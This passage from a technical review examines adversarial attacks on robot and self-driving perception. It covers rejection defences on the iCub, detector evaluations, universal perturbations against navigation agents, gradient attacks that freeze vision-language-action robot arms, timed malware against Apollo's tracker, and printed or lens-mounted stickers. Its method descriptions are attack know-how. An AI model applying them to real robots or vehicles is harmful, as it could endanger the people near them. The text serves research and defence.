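*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that the scoring method contributed to the rise. It counts a rejected image as an error when there is no attack and as a success when there is one. If the iCub test did the same, an image that the robot had misread or rejected at a budget of zero could count as correct after a tiny perturbation. The error rate on unperturbed images was around a third, so many images would have been in this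 position. The early part of the curve is therefore poor evidence of protection.

Sotgiu and colleagues extended the defence by applying an RBF classifier to each of three network layers and combining their outputs with a fourth RBF classifier. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the same attack objective as on the iCub, except that it ignored the rejection class's score. They set the original and extended defences to reject 10% of unperturbed images. Both did better than an undefended network, and the extended defence did slightly better than the original, but both failed once the perturbations were large enough.

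### Noise that moves the features

To find out why the defence failed, Melis and colleagues measured how far a small change to an image moves its deep features. They altered each training image by an L2 distance of 10, once with random noise and once with an adversarial perturbation. Random noise moved the features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial perturbations moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

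A ratio of this size could arise even if the network's features changed in exact proportion to the pixels. For 49,152 values, the √n advantage of computed changes over random ones could reach about 222.

The test measures the network's sensitivity and is weak evidence of what an attacker could do through a camera. A distance of 10, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a twentieth of a brightness level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round the change away. The network still gave the detergent bottle the same label at ten times this distance. Melis and colleagues also don't report how far apart two different objects usually are in feature space, so it is unclear how large a shift of 2.386 is by comparison.

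Still, the test shows that the weakness is in the frozen network. The classifier receives only the 4,096 features, so if a detergent image's features match a cup's, no change to the classifier can make it recognise the detergent. Melis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to train the network itself so that small changes to an image cause only small changes to its features.

### Later attempts to detect altered images

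The iCub defence is one of many detectors, which try to recognise altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

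One of the ten detectors is almost the same as the iCub defence. It compares an image's late-layer features with those of training images that have the predicted label, and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. On MNIST, it forced the attacker to increase the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, the size at which people begin to notice something wrong. It failed on CIFAR-10, where in 80% of cases the altered image's features were more typical of its new class than the original's were of its own. This result, from an attack that made no attempt to avoid the detector, independently supports the explanation of why rejection failed on the iCub.

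Another detector added an extra class for adversarial images and caught 98.5% of them on MNIST when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the images grew by only 10%. The strongest of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether its answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by their first attack designed for it, but 98% got through after they changed the attack's objective. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times the usual change, which was still invisible to people.

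Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for these failures. Suppose a detector is reliable up to a distance ε, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that is reliable up to ε/2 and never declines to answer:

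1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

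The search is far too slow for practical use, but it is a good check on claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at eight brightness levels would imply that a classifier could reach 90% at four levels, but the best existing classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. A slow classifier that good may be possible, but researchers don't know how to gain robustness just by using more computation on each image. More likely, the attacks used to test those detectors were too weak.

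More recent work usually includes attacks on the detector itself. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker access to both the classifier and the detector and includes the detector's statistic in the attack's objective, while *GraphRectify* (2026) attacks both parts jointly in its final evaluation. The results are more modest than the early claims. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the original classifier fixed, as on the iCub, and trains a second network, the checker, to check its answers. The checker starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from perturbed images that fool the classifier and are hard for the checker. The system rejects an image when the checker gives too low a probability to the classifier's label.

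On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change pixel values by up to eight levels, 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the checker, which rejected about 5% of unaltered images. With an L2 budget of 3, 96% got past. On STL-10, whose images are larger, 38% got past with the same L2 budget. Image size probably explains much of this difference. The checker was trained on changes of up to eight levels, which have an L2 norm of at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image but 5.2 on a 96 × 96 STL-10 image. An L2 budget of 3 therefore exceeds its training range on CIFAR-10 but not on STL-10.

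A checker of this kind would be awkward for an iCub because it is a second full network that would need retraining whenever the robot learned a new object, and the robot was designed to avoid such retraining.

Research on detecting attacks against robots has not always adopted these stricter tests. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (March 2026), Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu propose a detector built on two frozen ImageNet networks. They cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results and acknowledge that adaptive attacks defeat many detectors, but they report results only for the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that takes no account of a detector. Against a model that labels every pixel of a scene, the attack reduced a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions from 1.00 to 0.48 at a budget of 0.02, or about five levels if pixel values run from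 0 to 1.

The paper does not report how often the detector catches attacks or raises false alarms. All 20 of its validation accuracies are 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which suggests that the validation set held only a few images. The paper provides evidence that the attack works, but it does not show that the detector works.

### The risk of sharing a frozen network

Sharawy and colleagues' design shows that researchers still build robot perception on frozen ImageNet networks, as in the 2017 design, but nobody seems to have counted how many robots rely on them. The iCub's developers later found that unmodified networks were not accurate enough on the robot's images without further training on those images. Developers of newer robots that use encoders such as CLIP may freeze or retrain them.

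When robots share a frozen network, an attacker has an easier task than in the iCub test. Melis and colleagues used the gradient of the robot's own classifier, which changes with every correction from the teacher. An attacker with a copy of the public network could instead alter a picture of a detergent until its features matched those of a cup. Any accurate classifier trained on the network's features would then probably label the picture "cup", even if the attacker had never seen the classifier's weights.

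Biggio and Roli had warned in 2017 about this widespread reuse of ImageNet networks, but they were concerned that someone might poison the shared training data. In an evasion attack, one perturbation could work on robots from different manufacturers that share a network, even if they recognise different objects. The reuse also limits what an owner can do after an attack. Showing the robot the real detergent again would update only the classifier, so the altered picture would still produce the features of a cup.

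## Navigation and driving experiments in simulation

The iCub test ended with a wrong label, and no robot acted on it. A simulator draws what the robot's camera would see, the robot's software chooses an action, and the simulator moves the virtual robot and draws the next view. This lets researchers count missed destinations and crashes instead of wrong labels.

### How errors grow or fade

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with 20 cm to spare on each side. In every frame, it steers back by a fifth of its distance from the centre line. If one misread frame pushes it 5 cm to the left, it is about 0.5 cm off centre ten frames later. But if a perturbation pushes it 5 cm to the left in every frame, it hits the wall, because the correction would not equal the push until the robot was 25 cm off centre. If each 5 cm push went left or right at random, the robot would typically be about 8 cm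 off centre.

The correction works only if the robot can detect that it is off course. A robot that estimates its position by adding up its own movements would drift 50 cm after ten pushes in the same direction. Errors can also compound, because a robot that has strayed sees views unlike its training images and may misclassify those too. If its distance from the centre grows by 10% per frame, an error of 5 cm becomes 34 cm after 20 frames. Some actions, such as closing a gripper on a wine glass, can't be corrected.

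As the robot moves, its camera's view changes, so the attacker has to recompute the perturbation for each frame or find one that works throughout the journey.

### One perturbation for a whole journey

In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) looked for a single perturbation that would stop a simulated robot from reaching its destination. They used Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes, and publicly released navigation programs, or agents, that had learned by trial and error. Each agent had up to 500 actions to reach a given point. Some agents used a colour camera and others a depth camera, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

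An ordinary universal perturbation makes the agent less likely to choose its preferred action, averaged over frames from undisturbed journeys. This treats all frames as equally important. It also ignores the fact that a successful attack sends the agent to places where it sees different frames. Ying and colleagues instead minimise the agent's reward over the whole journey:

J(δ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with δ added to every frame.

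Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

For example, 99 frames of a journey might show an open hall, where the agent recovers from any wrong turn, and one frame might show the doorway to its destination. A perturbation that changes 50 of the actions in the hall scores better on the ordinary measure than one that changes only the action at the doorway, but only the second stops the agent from reaching its destination.

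To minimise J, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to δ. Ying and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, this is the average of

Q × (gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken),

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after that action. The average covers the frames the agent sees under attack. The attacker runs a few journeys with the current perturbation, shifts the perturbation against this gradient, and repeats. At the end, the attacker rescales the perturbation to use the full budget.

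The two versions of the attack differ in how they estimate Q. The reward version uses the rewards that followed each action, or the agent's own estimate of them. The trajectory version uses only whether the agent arrived. It sets Q to zero for failed journeys, so it learns only from journeys on which the agent still succeeds.

The results are clearest for the depth-camera agent in 994 journeys through scenes from the Gibson collection. Its success rate was 0.92 without an attack, 0.44 under an ordinary universal perturbation, 0.09 under the reward version and 0.05 under the trajectory version. The attacker computed each perturbation from only five sample journeys.

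The advantage was much smaller in some other tests. In scenes from the Matterport3D collection, the ordinary perturbation already reduced the depth agent's success from 0.80 to 0.04. On a smaller test set of 100 journeys, all three attacks left success at 0.48 or 0.49. When the attacker could use 15 sample journeys on that set, the reward version reduced success to 0.16, while the ordinary perturbation still left it at 0.49.

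Ying and colleagues give the root-mean-square size of their colour perturbations as 0.5 but don't state the pixel scale, so it is unclear how visible the perturbations were. A size of 0.5 is half a brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but half the full range if they run from 0 to 1, which would probably hide much of the scene. The colour results, in which success on Gibson fell from 0.83 to 0.01, therefore can't be used as evidence about faint noise. The depth perturbations had a size of 0.03, which on a scale from 0 to 1 would be 30 cm for a camera with a range of 10 metres.

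Ying and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so any fixed pattern might have caused some of the drop in the Gibson success rate from 0.92 to 0.44. The choice of pattern did matter, since perturbations of equal size left the rate at either 0.44 or 0.05. The researchers suggest that an attacker could apply such a perturbation by sticking a patch on the sensor, but a patch blocks or tints light and would be unlikely to add a chosen amount to each depth reading.

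### Haze chosen by replaying the journey

An attacker who doesn't know an agent's weights can replay a journey many times and keep whichever perturbation disrupts the agent most. Li and Jiang (2026) tested this in *AdvNav* on two agents that follow written instructions through photographed buildings, moving between fixed viewpoints. The agents were HAMT, a transformer trained for the task, and MapGPT, which chooses where to go using a general vision-language model (tested with both Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V).

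The attack adds the same smooth pattern, which resembles haze or dust on the lens, to every frame of a journey. In each round, it tests ten candidate additions to this pattern by replaying the journey once with each. It keeps the most disruptive result, then combines and mutates the best candidates for the next round. It runs for up to 20 rounds, or 200 replays of the journey.

The final position alone is a poor guide for this search, because many patterns don't change the route. Li and Jiang therefore also use the probabilities the agent gives to each possible move. At every step, they subtract the probability of the correct move from that of the most likely wrong move, then add up the scores. If haze lowers the probability of the correct move from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises that of the wrong move from 0.2 to 0.4, the agent still goes the right way, but the score for that step rises from −0.5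 to −0.1. On a sample of instructions for HAMT, the attack succeeded 31% of the time when it used only the route, 46% with only the probabilities and 48% with both.

Li and Jiang compared the haze with three simpler disturbances, which they also tuned for each instruction. The table gives attack success rates for only the journeys that the agent completed when it was not attacked.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
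|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Change of brightness | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black patch | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |

Most of the effect on MapGPT looks like general sensitivity to image changes. Tuned Gaussian noise, which has no designed spatial pattern, achieved almost 90% of the haze's success rate with both models, and changing the brightness alone made about half the journeys fail. HAMT was less sensitive to noise, but a random search among haze patterns still succeeded on 23% of the sample, about half the rate of the full attack. Li and Jiang don't give the perturbation budget as a number, so the haze may have done better partly because it was stronger.

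They also did not replay the undisturbed journeys. An agent that completes a journey 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts without any attack. The MapGPT figures suggest that its results may vary between runs. The haze and Gaussian noise tests with Qwen3-VL both used 165 instructions, but 65.96% fits 62 failures out of 94 originally successful journeys, while 58.76% fits 57 out of 97. The agent therefore seems to have completed a different number of journeys without an attack in each test. Chance should matter less for HAMT if it always chooses its most probable move.

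The attacker also needs to repeat the same journey from the same starting point. This might be possible for a delivery robot with a fixed route, if the attacker has a copy of its software and a model of the building. It is much harder for a household robot that gets a new instruction each time.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model produces a robot's next movement directly from a camera image and a written instruction. The best evidence that faint noise can disrupt such a model comes from *ADVLA*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), who attacked the public model OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects.

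Zhang and colleagues' attack runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every new frame to move the image's features as far as possible from their original direction. It needs the weights of the image encoders and of the layer that connects them to the language model, but not those of the language model that chooses the movement. They ran 500 trials on each of four groups of tasks.

Without an attack, the arm failed 23.5% of the time. Random noise with a budget of two, four or eight brightness levels hardly changed this, giving failure rates between 24% and 25%. Computed noise raised the failure rate to 39% with two levels and 91% with four. Every trial failed with eight levels, or with four levels when PGD ran for six steps instead of four. Changing only the tenth of the image where the encoder's attention was highest worked about as well. General sensitivity to noise therefore explains almost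 none of this effect.

The attack requires very fast access to the robot's images. Each PGD step took about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so six steps take 0.36 seconds per frame. A simulator can be paused until the attack finishes, but a real arm would keep moving during that time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, avoid having to recompute the perturbation by making the robot stand still. They argue that wrong movements quickly change the camera's view and cancel the perturbation, while a frozen robot's camera keeps the view for which the attacker computed it. Their algorithm alternates between finding wordings of the instruction that resist the attack and changing the image to overcome them.

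With a budget of four levels, the altered images stopped OpenVLA in 95% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73% and π₀ in 60% when the models were given instructions the attack had not used. Random noise had no effect on SpatialVLA or π₀ and stopped OpenVLA in 8% of cases. Ordinary PGD, computed for a single instruction, stopped OpenVLA in 17% of cases and π₀ in 2.5%. These rates apply to individual images. How long a real robot would stay frozen also depends on whether anything else in the scene moves.

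Visible patches can disrupt these models too. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the model π₀-FAST failed 14.5% of LIBERO tasks without a patch, 20.8% with an ordinary patch and 100% with a computed adversarial patch. Having any patch in view accounts for only about six percentage points of the increase.

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, cites earlier work in which noise of 16 levels cut OpenVLA's success from 95% to under 5%, and offers a proof that a model must trade capability against robustness. But the proof only adds separate upper limits on the two quantities, which doesn't prevent a model from reaching both limits at once. The combined limit is also very loose. For OpenVLA with a noise budget of four levels, it is about 5,000 nats (a unit of information), while the model's measured capability is about 7.5 nats.

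### Attacks on visual localisation

Some robots find their position by comparing the current camera image with images taken at known places. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* tested the fast gradient sign method on recordings of drives through Oxford, computing the perturbations on MixVPR, a place-matching network. The share of images that MixVPR matched to within three metres of the correct position fell from 86% to 25%, and its average error rose from about 3 to 354 metres. The same perturbed images affected three other methods less. For one of them, SALAD, the share of correct matches fell from 85% to 68%, and the average error rose only from 1.8 to 2.4 metres.

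The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, and the attack used the correct positions to find the most damaging change. The test also used recordings rather than a closed loop, so position errors couldn't affect the robot's movement. On a moving robot, an error of hundreds of metres might do less harm than a small one. A navigation program that uses the robot's speed of one metre a second to check positions can reject a sudden jump across the city, but it may accept an error that grows by a few centimetres per frame.

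In a second experiment in the paper, the robot can respond to attacks by switching between two speeds. The attacker disturbs 70% of images at one speed and 10% at the other, and the safer speed changes along the route. A simulated detector catches 75% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 25% of the other images, and the robot chooses whichever speed produces fewer alarms. For one matching method in an office, this reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.42 metres, but the largest error stayed at about 35 metres. The detector's alarms were generated randomly at these fixed rates, so the experiment shows how accurate a detector would have to be, but not whether anyone can build one that withstands an adaptive attack.

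In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) attack systems that store compressed image features. Their results are hard to interpret because their derivation appears to contain a sign error. Minimising the loss they give would make the altered image's features more like the original's.

### Misleading a car's tracker at the right moment

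A self-driving car's tracker often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be and then adjusts the prediction toward the latest detection. The filter assumes that detection errors are random and average out to zero.

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) exploit this assumption with RoboTack, malware that reads and alters a self-driving car's live camera feed. It shifts the detected position of another car or a pedestrian in one direction over several frames, keeping each shift within one standard deviation of the detector's normal error. As with the robot in the corridor, small errors in the same direction add up, whereas random ones would mostly cancel. RoboTack can make the tracker report that an object is leaving the self-driving car's lane, entering it or no longer there.

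The RoboTack malware also determines when to attack. A small neural network takes the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration of the nearest object and predicts how much safety margin the car would have left after a given number of altered frames. The margin is the distance the car can travel without a collision minus the distance it needs to stop. The malware attacks only if it can reduce the margin far enough in a short time.

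Jha and colleagues tested the RoboTack attack on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulated car with two cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. In scenarios where a crash was possible, RoboTack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs, or 52.6%. When the same false movements started at random times, there were accidents in 29 of 568 runs, or 5.1%. Making a pedestrian disappear typically took 14 altered frames, a little under a second, and caused an accident in 83% of runs. Making a vehicle disappear typically took 48 frames and caused an accident in 32% of runs. Jha and colleagues explain this difference by noting that the LiDAR recognised vehicles at distances where it missed pedestrians, so its data could contradict the false camera data.

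This is strong evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence about faint perturbations. Jha and colleagues describe the pixel changes as almost invisible, but they give no limit on their size. They implemented the attack steps with fault injection, which inserts errors into the software, and don't report how often computed pixel changes moved the detected object as intended. Because the simulator stopped at distances under four metres, they also counted any run in which the safety margin fell below that as an accident, though some of these cars might have stopped in time.

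### Why hiding a stop sign may not be enough

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't choose when each car misreads it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five published attacks on stop signs against four object detectors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them beside a road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. In simulation, they then removed the sign from the detector's output at those rates.

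On average, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but none made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The tracker always recorded the sign while the car still had room to stop, and it drops a sign only after a set number of consecutive misses. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. With Apollo's settings, a tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row, and the chance that six given frames at that distance all miss is less than one in a million.

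The highest figure, 71%, also overstates what the attack did. It was for a detector called YOLO v2, which often missed the ordinary sign:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71% miss rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector also missed the ordinary sign every time. Between 10 and 20 metres, the altered sign was slightly easier to detect than the ordinary one. The attack success rate would be much lower if it counted only cases where the detector would have detected the ordinary sign.

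Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to weight each sign size by how long the sign appears at that size as a car approaches, ignoring distances at which the car could no longer stop. Earlier attackers had optimised their stickers equally for signs of all sizes in the image. At constant speed, a sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. Its size in the image is proportional to 1 divided by the distance, so the time it spends near a given size s is proportional to 1/s².

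With the redesigned stickers, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average. For the detector YOLO v5, the violation rate was 10% at 25 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. Yet the redesign raised the average share of frames in which the sticker hid the sign from this detector only from 41% to 62%. The old attack on YOLO v2 had a higher share, 71%, but caused no violations. The average share of frames in which a sticker hides the sign is therefore a poor guide to whether a car will stop.

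The old attacks sometimes caused violations when Wang and colleagues changed the braking and tracker settings in a further test at 35 miles per hour. The old attack on YOLO v5 still caused none when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system. Stopping distance explains the difference. The car needs about 36 metres to stop from this speed with gentle braking, and at that distance the old sticker hid the sign in nearly every frame. With harder braking it needs about 20 metres, where the sticker seldom hid the sign.

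An older attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer, was also more dangerous than the stop-sign attacks. It led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to stop signs under particular settings, not to physical attacks in general.

### What the simulators leave out

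Most of these experiments add the perturbation directly to the image the network receives, bypassing the lens, sensor and image processor. A simulated camera can also produce the same pixels in every frame while nothing moves, which helps an attack that freezes the robot. A real camera's noise changes from frame to frame, and the light may change too.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by filming printed signs, although they filmed in sunny weather with a phone instead of a car's own camera. Their simulator treats each missed detection as an independent random event. Real misses can come in runs, for example when sunlight reflects off a sign for a second. A tracker that drops a sign only after several consecutive misses would then lose it more often, so the simulation may underestimate the danger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their attacks would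 work on a complete real car.

The simulators also simplify the consequences of errors. HAMT and MapGPT jump between fixed viewpoints, so they can't hit a table or fall down the stairs. LIBERO counts an arm that runs out of time as a failure, the same as one that swings into a person. A bumper, a force sensor or a nearby person with an emergency switch might stop a real robot.

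## Trials with real cameras, robots and vehicles

In trials with real hardware, an attacker can add a perturbation to the scene, the lens or the camera's digital stream. A perturbation added at a later stage has to withstand less of the camera's optics and processing, but the attacker has to get closer to the robot to add it.

### Printed images and the dispute over distance

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether perturbations still fool a classifier when the image comes from a camera, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the results with Inception v3. They held the phone roughly square to the page in normal indoor light, and software used codes in the corners of the page to straighten and crop each picture.

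The table compares the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, with an attack that takes many small steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It shows the network's accuracy, with about 100 images per row.

| Attack and budget | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
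| One step, 4 levels | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Many steps, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many steps, 4 levels | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The many-step attack was much stronger on stored files, but it lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. At four levels, it had almost no effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks use subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. In separate digital tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% to 90% of the errors that such attacks caused, while changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 20%.

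Attacks that fooled the network with high confidence as stored files could still fail once printed and photographed. When the researchers printed only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, photographing the prints undid 88% of the many-step attacks at 16 levels, compared with 72% for randomly chosen images.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a sign from changing distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, which is easily visible. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5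 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. A sign three times as far away covers a ninth as many pixels, so each pixel averages over more of the fine pattern.

They also fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it detected a sports ball in two frames and identified the sign correctly in the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames, much as the tracker did in the later stop-sign simulations.

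Lu and colleagues' evidence was weaker than their paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most unaltered signs too, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One attack, which used coarser patterns computed against a separate traffic-sign classifier, became more effective with distance. The detector found 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones. The evidence on angle came from a single poster, which the detector mistook for a toilet from one direction at a distance of about 20 centimetres. They called this test simple and left open whether anyone could build examples that work under most viewing conditions.

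### Optimising over many views

An answer came in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which includes the changes of view in the attack itself. If x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ the altered one and t a randomly chosen way of viewing it, the attacker maximises the average over t of

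log P(chosen class | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x).

The first term favours patterns that produce the chosen error from many views. The second keeps the altered object looking like the original by penalising the distance between them, measured on a colour scale designed to match human perception. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

To disguise a turtle as a rifle, for example, the attack does the following:

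1. It picks a batch of random views, which differ in rotation, distance, background, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.
2. It draws the turtle as it would appear in each view and computes the average score.
3. It computes how the score would change with each part of the turtle's surface pattern. This is straightforward because each pixel in a drawn view is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern, plus a constant.
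4. It adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats with new views.

In simulation, the method produced 200 patterns for ten objects, and Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label in 83% of views on average. Athalye and colleagues then made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and correctly in ten. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

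This result disproved the idea that a change of angle is enough to protect a classifier. It was weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera distances ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while Lu's group had tripled the distance. The network also only had to classify a single object, whereas a detector has to locate the object first.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, later reported patterns that fooled the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects. The patterns also carried over well between video sequences, but the perturbations had to be large.

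### Why surviving the camera makes a perturbation easier to see

The four-value mug-or-bowl classifier, which scores an image x as w·x − 1.1 with w = (2, −1, 3, −2), shows why the perturbation has to grow. It gives the image (0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7) a score of 1.2 − 0.6 + 2.1 − 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.2 and labels it "mug". Close up, an attacker can change the label by lowering the first and third values and raising the second and fourth, each by just over 0.025.

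Suppose that from further away, the camera blends each pair of neighbouring values into their average. The original image stays the same because its neighbouring values are equal, but the attacker's increases and decreases cancel out, and the score returns to 0.2. To change the answer at both distances, the attacker has to lower all four values together. This reduces the score by only twice the change in each value, so each value has to fall by more than 0.1, four times as much as before. It also creates a broad dark area instead of a fine texture.

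Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation. By their measure of visible difference, the perturbations on simulated 3D objects were about 100 times as large as those on flat images, which had to work under only small rotations, shifts and changes of size.

Printing can also make a change harder for people to see. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on vote-counting software, treats changes below eight levels as unnoticeable on a screen, but accepts 16 levels as unnoticeable on paper. Ballots are a favourable case for the attacker, though, because a ballot scanner captures every sheet from nearly the same distance and angle, while a robot's camera views objects from varying distances and angles.

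Attackers can also avoid the trade-off by using light that the camera records but people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes projecting near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. In a car park, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases across four scenarios. The researchers aligned the projector by hand using the victim camera's live picture, which an attacker at the roadside would not normally have. The attack also works only if the camera's filter lets some infrared through.

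Viewing angle is also a problem for attacks on robot arms, because many arms have a camera on the wrist that moves with every action. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that this severely limits flat printed patches, and proposes three-dimensional objects that are adversarial from many sides. But wrist cameras can also be a weak point. In a comparison of camera views, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object reduced task success by 16% to 21% when only wrist cameras saw it, and by 12% to 15% when only the overhead camera did. The paper suggests that wrist cameras provide more of the information the arm needs. It also tested its object on a physical Aloha robot.

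Tests of visible patches also need a comparison with random patches, because any unfamiliar patch in view can cause some failures. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), random patches alone made the robot-control model OpenVLA fail more often. Patches designed for the attack raised the failure rate by a further 24 to 64 percentage points, to 100%.

### Stickers and displays on the lens

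A sticker on the lens stays in the same place in the image, so it avoids the problem of changing angles. However, it cannot produce fine detail, because the lens cannot focus on something so close. A small opaque dot on the sticker becomes a large, blurry, translucent spot in the image. In a 2019 experiment, Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, printing a smaller dot only made the spot fainter.

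They therefore started with what a printer and lens can produce. They photographed scenes with and without single printed dots and fitted a simple model to the difference:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × colour of the dot,

where α is largest at the centre of the spot and fades toward its edge. If α reaches 0.3, as in one of their illustrations, the spot can change a pixel by up to 76 brightness levels. This far exceeds the usual budgets of four or eight, but the result may look like dust or a smudge.

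The attack places dots one at a time, trying 2,025 positions and ten printable colours for each and keeping the most damaging combination. After several rounds it adjusts the positions slightly. The printed stickers had six dots.

Li and colleagues filmed five 1,000-frame videos through such stickers, showing a keyboard, a stop sign or a coffee mug from various angles and distances. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label in 43% to 61% of frames and the correct label in 19% to 33%. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from simulating ten dots on stored keyboard photographs, not from these videos.

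The paper does not report results for the same videos without a sticker, so the fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. Even on unaltered ImageNet photographs, the network recognised only 64% of street signs. The attackers' success in producing the labels they chose is better evidence that the stickers worked, because ordinary errors would rarely all produce the same label. The network labelled a stop sign a guitar pick in 61% of frames, which is unlikely to be due to viewing angle. Labelling a keyboard "space bar" is weaker evidence, because a keyboard includes a space bar.

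Each video showed a single object, and the attack succeeded less often on varied photographs. The six-dot pattern made the classifier label the filmed keyboard as a mouse in 55% of frames, compared with 36% of stored keyboard pictures.

*The Translucent Patch* (2020) extended the idea to detectors. Its sticker, printed with several ovals, hides every object of one class but still lets the detector find objects of other classes. The attacker needs access to the lens, for example through the supply chain.

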